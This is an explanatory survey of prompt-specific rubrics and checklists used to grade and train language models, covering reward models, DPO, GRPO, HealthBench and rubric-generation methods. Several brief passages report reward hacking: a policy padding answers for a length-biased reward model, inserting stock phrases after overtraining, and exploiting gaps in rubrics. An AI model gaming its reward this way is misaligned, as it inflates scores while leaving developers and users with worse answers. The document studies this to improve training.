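# Prompt-specific rubrics and checklists as reward signals for language models

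## What are prompt-specific criteria, and what were they meant to replace?

A prompt-specific criterion is a statement or yes/no question that a person or language model writes to grade responses to a single prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a sentence with the word "dense". One criterion is whether the text contains "dense", which would be irrelevant to a request for medical advice. Another is whether the text is a coherent and grammatical sentence.

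Researchers first used lists of prompt-specific criteria to evaluate models' answers. Since 2025 they have also used the resulting grades to train models. This is an alternative to the older practice of grading every answer on the same few qualities chosen by developers, such as helpfulness and honesty.

### How a model learns from a reward

A language model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good answers. Then they have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the score is called the *reward*. The policy picks its words partly at random, so it can produce different answers to the same prompt, and it learns from the differences in their rewards.

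The policy drifts toward whatever earns reward, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. The simplest source is in mathematics and programming, where a program compares the final answer with a known correct one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This works only where there is a checkable answer, and no program can determine whether advice to a nervous patient was good.

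For open-ended requests, developers have long relied on a *reward model*. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a second neural network learns to give the preferred responses higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual assumption behind this training, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

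P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The score comes with no explanation, which causes problems. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of length. If a reward model scores long answers higher regardless of quality, the policy learns to pad its answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The reward goes up, while the quality that developers wanted it to measure stays the same or gets worse.

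A developer can also skip the human comparisons and ask an existing language model, called the *judge*, to grade each response, say from 1 to 10. The judge needs no training of its own, but a bare request for a grade doesn't specify the criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues object that the judge then has to determine which aspects of an answer matter, as well as whether the answer has them.

Two training algorithms recur in this research, and they require different information from the reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against the starting model to keep the policy from moving too far from it. DPO uses only which response is better, not how much better it is.

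Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, needs a numerical reward for every response. The current policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the best response gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the middle two get zero. Training then makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, every result would be zero and the rewards would provide no training signal. A judge that gives every response full marks is useless to GRPO, and it cannot choose a preferred response for DPO either.

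### One list for every prompt

Developers could make a bare grade less vague by writing down what they wanted. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about harmlessness for *Constitutional AI*. Under one of them, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, the researchers drew one principle at random and had a language model use it to pick the better response. This gave them 182,831 comparisons. They added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model to train the policy.

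Part of the attraction was that anyone could read the 16 principles, unlike tens of thousands of human preference labels, whose combined effect nobody can take in. But the principles were drawn at random, without regard to the prompt, and they were general enough that this hardly mattered. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the policy began to put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into its answers to most hostile prompts. A general standard of kindness allows such all-purpose answers. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

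*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied fixed criteria on a larger scale. GPT-4 graded 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written description of what each score meant. Splitting the grade seems to have helped a little. On a held-out set of human comparisons, a reward model that used the four scores picked the preferred response 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for one that used a single overall score. On the other three test sets, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. Cui and colleagues add that GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction side by side when it gave the aspect scores, but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores, so the splitting may not explain all of the improvement.

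ArmoRM, the reward model of Wang and colleagues, comes closest to using different criteria for each prompt. It predicts 19 ratings for every response, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. A small additional network takes the prompt as input and produces a weight for each rating, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a math problem. However, the 19 ratings are the same for every prompt. If a user wants a function that sorts invoices by due date, ArmoRM can put more weight on correctness and code style, but it has no rating specifically for whether the function sorts by due date.

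The basic complaint about fixed criteria is that a list that has to suit every prompt cannot mention what any particular prompt asked for. Viswanathan and colleagues question whether a fixed set can ever be comprehensive.

### Criteria, rubrics and checklists

Papers differ in how they use the terms for prompt-specific criteria. A *criterion* is one statement or question that a response either satisfies or does not. A *rubric*, a term from education, is the set of criteria for grading responses to a prompt, usually with weights. A *checklist* is a rubric made of yes/no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), calls yes/no criteria "atomic" because the judge answers whether a response does something, not how well.

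Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward that follows from a rubric as a weighted average:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. In the "dense" example, the first criterion has a weight of 100 and the second 75, so a response that contains the word but makes no grammatical sense would earn 100/175, or 0.57. Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking an answer against a known one is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. In this view, a rubric extends the method that works for mathematics to prompts where correctness has several parts and a program cannot check all of them.

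Viswanathan and colleagues use a stricter definition of a checklist, under which a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes. The list must therefore be complete, because if it omits a requirement, responses that fail that requirement can still pass.

### "Translate to Spanish"

A simple request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish shows most clearly what the questions add. The checklist's two equally weighted questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. Viswanathan and colleagues compare a correct translation with a jumble of Spanish, scraps of English and Chinese characters. They list the scores alongside those for two other prompts, the sentence with "dense" and a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects command at fire-service incidents.

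| Response | Reward model | Judge without checklist | Verification program | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish: correct translation | 25.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Spanish: garbled text | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| "Dense": a good sentence | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| "Dense": another good sentence | 8.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Dyspraxia: coherent answer | 77.2 | 100.0 | none | 83.6 |
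| Dyspraxia: garbled answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | none | 13.6 |

The judge without a checklist gave the garbled translation 100.0 out of 100. Each score is the average of 25 separate grades, so practically every grade was perfect and the result was not a fluke. With the two questions added to a nearly identical prompt, the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave 95.2 and 0.0.

Still, six responses that the researchers picked as examples cannot show how often this happens. The judge without a checklist recognized that the garbled answer about dyspraxia was bad. Skywork, a leading reward model, caught both garbled texts. Its weakness was inconsistency in the "dense" example, where it gave one good sentence 33.1 and another 8.0. The verification program, code that checks a criterion exactly where that is possible, passed the garbled translation. Because the method averages the program's verdict with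 the judge's, this raised the score of a worthless answer.

### From grading tool to training reward

Generated checklists were first used for evaluation. In 2024 Cook and colleagues had language models write a checklist from each instruction, then used the checklists to assess answers and improve them without further training. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversation in which physicians wrote the criteria. Two groups turned lists of this kind into training rewards in July 2025. Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and used the scores to choose pairs for DPO. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI generated rubrics for about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science, and trained with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt. Both groups reported better results on most tests than with fixed criteria.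 Viswanathan and colleagues still added one fixed requirement to every list, about staying on topic and matching the tone of the request.

Later work borrows HealthBench's criteria for both training and testing. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message that the model has to answer. Models generated most of the conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, reports that HealthBench's makers filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency before 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the criteria. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

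Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one worth +7, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one worth −8, for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in the paper's 3,611 conversations described something to avoid. A judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

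*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response mentions fluids but gives no dose and never says to call anyone, so on these four criteria it earns 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

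Papers describe the next step differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which also follows the official protocol, lets a single conversation's score stay negative. When the score is used as a reward, a floor at zero gives a dangerous answer the same reward as an empty one, so training does not steer the policy toward the empty one.

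The criteria differ from one conversation to the next, but HealthBench assigns each of them to one of five fixed axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. It also sorts the conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. The axes resemble UltraFeedback's four aspects, but GPT-4 had to grade truthfulness directly in UltraFeedback, while HealthBench's judge answers narrow questions about topics such as warfarin or antibiotics, and those answers are added up to give a score for each axis. This makes very different conversations comparable. Agnoli and colleagues, for instance, could report that Google's AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. HealthBench also has 34 more general, predefined criteria on critical behaviors, which several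 physicians validated and which apply to many conversations.

### What is in dispute

All this detail may not be necessary. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped HealthBench criteria by meaning and condensed them into 29 reusable ones. For example, it reduced one criterion about preserving a patient's details and another about not inventing laboratory results to the same rule against making things up. If 29 general criteria can cover most of what thousands of specific ones cover, writing new criteria for each prompt may add less precision than the Spanish example suggests.

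Even rubrics written by experts have faults. Physicians wrote HealthBench by hand, yet *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation that clinicians reviewed, found contradictory criteria that came from merging several physicians' lists. It also found one that a reviewer considered impossible to judge: "The response has no factually incorrect information". In a conversation about leg cramps, two negative criteria were the reverse of two positive ones, so the rubric scored the same behavior twice. The hemophilia rubric has nearly the same flaw, since a response that never mentions calling for help both misses 10 points and loses 10. Grading is uncertain too. When Agnoli and colleagues rechecked 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts, the judge GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was only 0.707, and physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. For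 training, language models usually write the lists as well as grade by them, and the model being trained will learn to exploit any gaps in the lists.

Checking responses against a rubric one criterion at a time takes many more judgments than scoring them with a reward model. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues have 7 to 20 criteria each. For 16 responses to a prompt, a judge would have to make 112 to 320 judgments before the policy could learn from that prompt, while a reward model would produce 16 scores.

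Because a criterion is a plain sentence, a user could in principle read it, delete it or write a better one, which nobody can do with a reward model's score. Anthropic made a similar argument for its constitution, but that had only 16 principles. Viswanathan and colleagues generated 130,000 lists, so a user who wants a say in how a model answers would need a way to find the few that matter to them.

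## How does a model write the criteria for a prompt?

Writing 130,000 checklists by hand is impractical, so researchers have a language model, the *rubric generator*, write them. It usually writes one list per prompt before training starts, and the list then stays fixed. The simplest procedure gives the generator only the prompt. Other procedures add sample answers, a trusted answer, a ranking of answers, or criteria that people wrote for similar prompts. This extra material can greatly change the list.

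### From the prompt alone

In TICK (Cook et al., 2024), the generator works from the instruction alone, picking out the separate requirements and turning each one into a yes/no question. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives a full prompt for a similar method applied to medical conversations. The prompt tells the generator to act as a physician writing criteria for the chatbot's next reply, based only on the conversation and what matters clinically. The generator assigns each criterion positive or negative points, as in HealthBench, and returns the list as JSON. Dhole and Agichtein used Qwen3-14B as the generator after finding that smaller models in the same family often broke the format.

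A model that sees only the prompt has to write the criteria from the prompt and its own general knowledge. That knowledge can help, because people leave much of what they want unsaid. *RubricBench* (2026), a test of model-written rubrics, also had human annotators work from the prompt alone, so that the answers could not influence their criteria. Its guidelines give the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user mentions neither.

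Models often write flawed criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that a model given only the instruction may just restate it as questions. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rubric drift" for criteria that are generic, invented or unrelated to what models actually write.

Such a list can make a judge less accurate than having no list. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested how often judges picked the better of two answers with and without a rubric. The test used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which has hard questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and 10,200 pairs from PPE, in which people voted on chatbots' answers. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

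| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |

On JudgeBench, both judges did worse than chance with the prompt-only rubrics. Ties may be part of the reason, because an answer wins only if it earns more points than the other, and two answers often satisfy the same generic criteria. Prompt-only rubrics are not always harmful. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports a November 2026 test on RubricBench in which the judge was right 47.1% of the time with them and 47.0% without.

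### From sample answers

Viswanathan and colleagues count something as a requirement if an answer fails without it. To find requirements, they had four models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction so that the answers would vary in quality. They then gave the instruction and the answers to a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and told it to write a checklist covering all the ways an answer could fail. The model also rated the importance of each checklist question from 0 to 100.

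The sample answers show mistakes that models actually make. The policy was itself a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so its mistakes were probably similar. The checklist could still omit a mistake that none of the four models made.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared this procedure with the prompt-only one by writing checklists both ways for the 500 instructions in InFoBench, a test of instruction-following. GPT-4o graded all the checklists, and the researchers themselves graded those for 50 of the easier instructions.

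| Quality of the checklist | Researchers: prompt only | Researchers: with sample answers | GPT-4o: prompt only | GPT-4o: with sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Natural (follows from the instruction) | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One requirement per question | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

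The researchers and GPT-4o both preferred the checklists written with sample answers, but for different reasons. The researchers found them more comprehensive, while GPT-4o found them less comprehensive. The researchers also thought their questions separated one requirement from another much better, but GPT-4o had almost no complaints about this in either version.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each set of checklists. On FollowBench, which gives models several constraints at once, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with the prompt-only checklists and to 75.3% with the others. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the average fell from 77.3 to 76.9 with the prompt-only checklists and rose to 78.6 with the others, although the researchers say small differences on this test are probably noise. On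 InFoBench, both sets raised the score from 78.1 to about 84. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model had already learned to follow instructions, so it learned little from questions that restate the prompt.

The experiment at Meta also favors writing rubrics with sample answers rather than from the prompt alone, but the evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. Rubrics written with sample answers beat using no rubric in only one of the four tests, GPT-4o on JudgeBench, and were slightly worse in the other three.

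### From a reference answer

Sample answers can show a generator what goes wrong without telling it what is right. Gunjal and colleagues therefore gave their generators a *reference answer*, a trusted answer to the question, which came with the datasets they used. They set four requirements for a good rubric:

- It should draw on expert knowledge of the facts, reasoning and conclusions that a correct answer needs.
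- It should cover several aspects of quality, including common mistakes.
- It should give more weight to what matters more, so that correct facts count for more than a clear style.
- Each criterion should make sense by itself, so that a judge can check it without looking anything up.

GPT-4o wrote the criteria for medicine, and o3-mini wrote them for science. The models put each criterion into one of four categories. *Essential* criteria, weighted 5, cover facts or safety checks without which an answer is invalid. *Important* criteria, weighted 3 or 4, cover key reasoning and completeness. *Optional* criteria, weighted 1 or 2, cover helpful extras. *Pitfall* criteria, weighted −1 or −2, cover common mistakes or omissions. The instructions allowed up to 20 criteria, but the average was 7.5.

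One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has an Essential criterion for using the formula and another for recommending about 150. A generator without the reference answer might well have produced the formula, but nothing in particular would have led it to 150. If the reference answer were wrong about 150, the criterion would be wrong too, and training would reward the error.

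Even when the generator is given a reference answer, it can supply much of the rubric itself. For a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, the reference is one sentence, "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene", but the rubric has seven criteria. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a mistake for emulsifiers. The generator copied the word into an Important criterion, so an answer has to explain how "immulcifiers" affect solubility to meet that criterion.

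Pitfalls caused a different problem. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so that satisfying one earns credit. But in their published prompt for medicine, they instruct the generator to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is that the answer does not mention the risks of overcorrection. If that criterion is taken literally, an answer satisfies it by leaving the risks out. In a separate experiment, removing all the pitfalls left the trained policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty anticipating the mistakes that matter.

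Reference answers clearly helped. On the same conversations, a policy trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% when o3-mini was given reference answers and 32.4% when it was not. Changing which model wrote the rubrics made less difference. Without references, the policy trained with GPT-4o's rubrics scored highest, at 34.2%, and the one trained with rubrics from the far smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct still scored 31.9%.

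### From better and worse answers

Many prompts have no trusted answer, but developers do have large collections of answers with a record of which ones are better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, use these records to write criteria. Their generator receives a prompt and either a preferred and a rejected answer or a longer ranked list. It follows three steps:

1. It turns every explicit demand in the prompt, such as a length limit, into a "hard rule".
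2. It looks for specific differences that make the better answers better.
3. It rewrites each difference as a general "principle".

For example, one user asks for "I was delighted to hear from you" to be made negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both are negative, so the hard rule about negation does not separate them. By comparing them, the generator derives the principle that the answer should preserve the original meaning while negating it, which only the preferred answer does.

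In the third step, the instructions declare any criterion invalid if it mentions a concrete fact, name, event or topic. If the better answer correctly said that Zeus is a myth, the generator may note this in the second step but must replace it with something general in the third. This stops the rubric from describing the preferred answer, which would be unfair to a good answer that took another approach. It also makes the criteria much less specific to the prompt. For example, the rubric for a question about investing in carbon capture includes a principle about "precise and concise language", which would suit almost any prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' criterion about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate would be invalid under these rules.

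Liu and colleagues then filter the results. They show a judge the rubric and each possible pair of answers, and compare its picks with the recorded preferences. They discard the rubric if the judge gets fewer than half of the pairs right, and otherwise keep it only for the pairs the judge got right. Four ranked answers make six pairs, so if the judge gets four right, the rubric stays in the dataset for those four. When there are only two answers, the judge must get the one pair right.

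This catches rubrics that favor the wrong answer, but it tests all the criteria together, so a bad one can pass alongside good ones. A judge might also pick the right answer without relying on the rubric. Some of the recorded preferences also come from models. UltraFeedback's are based on GPT-4's scores, and Liu and colleagues used two reward models to rank the answers to the science and medicine prompts. If these models favor long answers, the generator may write a plausible-sounding principle that also favors them.

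There is some evidence that criteria work better when a model writes them by contrasting attempts than when it writes them from reference answers. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training models that search for information, compares the two approaches at three model sizes. Criteria from contrasts between the policy's own attempts led to accuracy 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher than lists written from reference answers. However, the contrast-based criteria also had the advantage that the generator wrote them from fresh attempts during training, while the reference-based lists stayed the same throughout.

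### Splitting broad criteria

A criterion that every answer satisfies gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Shen and colleagues start with a rubric written from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, the generator therefore splits it into narrower ones. The researchers compare this to a doctor who finds signs of inflammation, which could come from an infection, an autoimmune disease or a cancer, and orders more specific tests.

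Each new criterion must pass two filters. One removes any criterion that favors an answer from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. In the other, a language model removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process ends after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with an upper bound on the chance that the rubric as a whole picks the wrong answer. Slightly simplified, it is

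P(wrong pick) ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w contains the weights of the criteria, and μ measures how strongly each one tends to favor the better answer. Σ describes how much their verdicts vary at random and how strongly their errors are correlated. The bound falls as the fraction grows. Replacing one criterion with four independent criteria of equal quality makes the fraction four times as large, but using four copies of the same criterion leaves it unchanged. A criterion that favors the worse answer has a negative μ and reduces the numerator.

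With equal weights for all criteria, the finished rubrics raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 70.0% on JudgeBench and 71.2% on PPE, compared with 66.8% and 64.7% for the rubrics written in one pass with sample answers. The filter against weak answers is crude because GPT-4o is usually better than Llama 3 8B, but not in every respect. For example, it could remove a valid criterion about brevity because the weaker model wrote the shorter answer.

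Splitting a broad criterion into narrower ones can also lose part of its meaning. To prevent this, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the narrower criteria to cover the broad one together, and each to describe a necessary part of it. A model then rates every criterion from 0 to 1 on properties such as whether a judge could answer it with yes or no, whether different judges would read it the same way, and whether it contains exactly one requirement that an answer can fail.

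Li and colleagues make rubrics harder to satisfy by adding criteria. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each draft a rubric from a sample answer and general rules for writing rubrics. A model then merges the drafts, removing repetitions and resolving conflicts, which reduces the effect of any one model's blind spots. Next, a model examines two of the highest-scoring answers and writes extra criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, a requirement that code be correct might become a requirement that it handle an edge case in time proportional to the size of the input.

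The resulting dataset, RubricHub, covers about 110,000 prompts, with an average of more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. Even Qwen3-235B, a strong model, earned only about 60% of the available points, which left room for a policy to improve. When Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' questions and trained Qwen3-14B-Base with them, it scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 with the original rubrics. Some of that gain may come from newer models writing the rubrics, since GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the originals. The harder criteria may also reward qualities the user didn't care about, such as speed when the user asked only for working code, and the comparison doesn't measure this risk.

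### Borrowing from similar prompts

A generator can use rubrics that experts wrote for similar prompts as examples of what is worth checking. Dhole and Agichtein's method, RubricRAG, turns the new prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to find similar earlier prompts. The generator receives these prompts with their human-written rubrics, 20 of them for HealthBench and 5 for a smaller set of research questions.

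However, similar prompts can have misleading rubrics. Deng and colleagues imagine a user who wants a hotel room for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and mandatory fees. The closest earlier prompt asks for a family hotel for up to $300 a night, and its rubric covers the nightly rate but not fees. The rubric for a restaurant booking has a more useful criterion, that the total must include the service charge for large parties.

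Their method, RubricDuo, can find that criterion. In advance, a language model identifies the general requirement behind each old criterion and groups recurring requirements under shared concepts, such as "budget compliance". Each concept stays linked to the original criteria and prompts. For a new prompt, the generator selects the relevant concepts and drafts a rubric, using whole rubrics from similar prompts as examples. For each draft criterion, it then looks up old criteria that share the same concept and adapts any details that apply.

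Deng and colleagues tested this on 230 RubricBench prompts, using the rubrics from 917 others as the library. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, a judge picked the human-preferred answer 47.1% of the time. Adding randomly chosen old rubrics as examples did not change this. Choosing similar examples instead, as RubricRAG does, raised it to 50.7%, and RubricDuo raised it to 53.3%. RubricDuo's second pass through the draft added 3.2 points. Replacing its concepts with ordinary search for similar criteria, in the same two-step procedure, lowered the result only to 53.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

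The advantage also shrank with a newer generator. RubricDuo raised accuracy from 45.5% to 55.0% with Qwen3.5-flash, but only from 54.9% to 55.9% with Qwen3.8-flash. These results come from versions of one model on one benchmark, but they suggest that a better generator may already produce much of what the old rubrics would add.

### Training the generator

All of these procedures rely on instructions to an existing model. Researchers can also train a generator to write better criteria. The generator needs the extra information only during its own training, and can then write criteria from the prompt alone.

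Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce each rubric that passed their filter from its prompt, without seeing the better and worse answers behind it. They trained a second copy of the model as a judge. The two models together, called Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1 on a set of tests of picking the better answer. Qwen3-8B without this training averaged 57.7 when it did both jobs. Because they also trained the judge, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better criteria.

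Imitating good rubrics does not directly teach a generator which criteria help a judge, so *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for helping the judge. Its system, Rubric-ARM, starts with the same kind of imitation. The generator then writes a rubric, and the judge uses it to compare two answers. The generator earns 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer and 0 if not. The judge earns the same reward, plus another reward for addressing every criterion and explaining its decision in the required format. GRPO trains one model while the other stays fixed, and then they switch.

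Rubric-ARM trains the judge before the generator. If the judge picks correctly with probability p when using a given rubric, the variance of the 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), which is largest when the judge is guessing. This is the only source of noise in the reward for a correct pick while the judge trains on fixed rubrics. When the generator trains, differences between its rubrics add more noise, so it helps to have a competent judge by then. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the tests where Rubric-RM averaged 70.1, but training the generator first reduced Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4.

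One of the test prompts explains what war is and then asks, "Is a thumb war violent?" Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a hard rule that the answer must directly address whether a thumb war is violent, and its judge chose correctly. Two other judge models failed to focus on the question: one preferred an answer about real war, and the other did not reach a decision.

Still, the generator's reward depends on the rubric as a whole, so an irrelevant criterion doesn't lower it if the judge picks the right answer. Dhole and Agichtein instead reward a generator mainly for similarity to human-written rubrics, with smaller rewards for variety, correct format and suitable length. According to *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), Wang and Blanco have a separate model compare pairs of rubrics, then train the generator on that model's preferences. *GenRubric* (2026) starts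 from RubricHub's rubrics and adds 27,000 more for areas such as law, finance and code, including negative criteria limited to explicit, observable errors.

A generator rewarded for matching human rubrics may turn out different from one rewarded for helping a judge pick the correct response. Deng and colleagues also tested CaRG, which builds rubrics from a pool of reusable themes. On RubricBench, its criteria matched the human-written ones less closely than prompt-only criteria, but they raised the judge's accuracy from 47.1% to 50.9%.

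## How are answers graded and the verdicts combined into one reward?

A rubric with seven criteria produces seven verdicts on a response, but training needs a single number. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted average, dividing the weight of the criteria the response meets by the total weight of all the criteria. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is the same for a prompt with 20 criteria as for one with seven.

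If a rubric has only one criterion, the weight cancels and the reward is the verdict, as when a program checks the answer to a math problem. A rubric with several criteria gives partial credit, and the weights determine which failed criteria a response can make up for by meeting others.

### Two answers worth 0.81

In the rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, the generator gave each criterion its own numerical weight, but for training Gunjal and colleagues replaced these with one weight per category.

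| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 before reducing the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 |
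| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. The table states the last criterion positively because an answer would earn 0.9 for leaving out a safety warning under the generator's original wording. The formula works only if every criterion describes something good. HealthBench avoids this problem by using negative points.

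Suppose one answer recommends 150 but doesn't show the calculation or comment on the base deficit. It misses one Important criterion and the Optional one, so it earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A second answer recommends 400 but does everything else right. It earns the same reward, even though its error could harm the patient and the first answer is only incomplete.

Larger weights for the Essential criteria would separate these two answers, but in a weighted average, enough small successes can still make up for a large failure. For example, if each Essential criterion had a weight of 2, an answer with the right dose that missed all three Important criteria would earn 5.2/7.3, slightly less than the 5.3/7.3 for the answer that recommends 400.

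Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge decide how to combine the criteria. The judge reads the whole rubric, including the category names, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. They instruct the judge only to consider the criteria together and to give a lower rating when a response violates several. This version gave the best results overall, and they call fixed weights potentially "brittle". A judge that sees all the criteria at once can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying. But a rating of 7 doesn't show which criteria the response failed, and with only ten possible ratings, responses will often tie.

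### What GRPO does with the rewards

GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so a reward's effect on training depends on which other answers the policy wrote. Suppose the group contains a perfect answer, the two answers worth 0.81, and an answer that calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. The last answer meets only the criteria about the formula and the patient's values, so it earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the four answers get +1.05, +0.30, +0.30 and −1.65. Training then makes the answer that recommends 400 somewhat more likely.

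The difference between a response's reward and the group average is a sum over the criteria:

reward − group average = Σ wⱼ(cⱼ − c̄ⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, cⱼ is the verdict on whether the response meets it, and c̄ⱼ is the share of responses in the group that meet it. All four answers use the formula, so cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are both 1 for that criterion, and it contributes nothing even though it is Essential.

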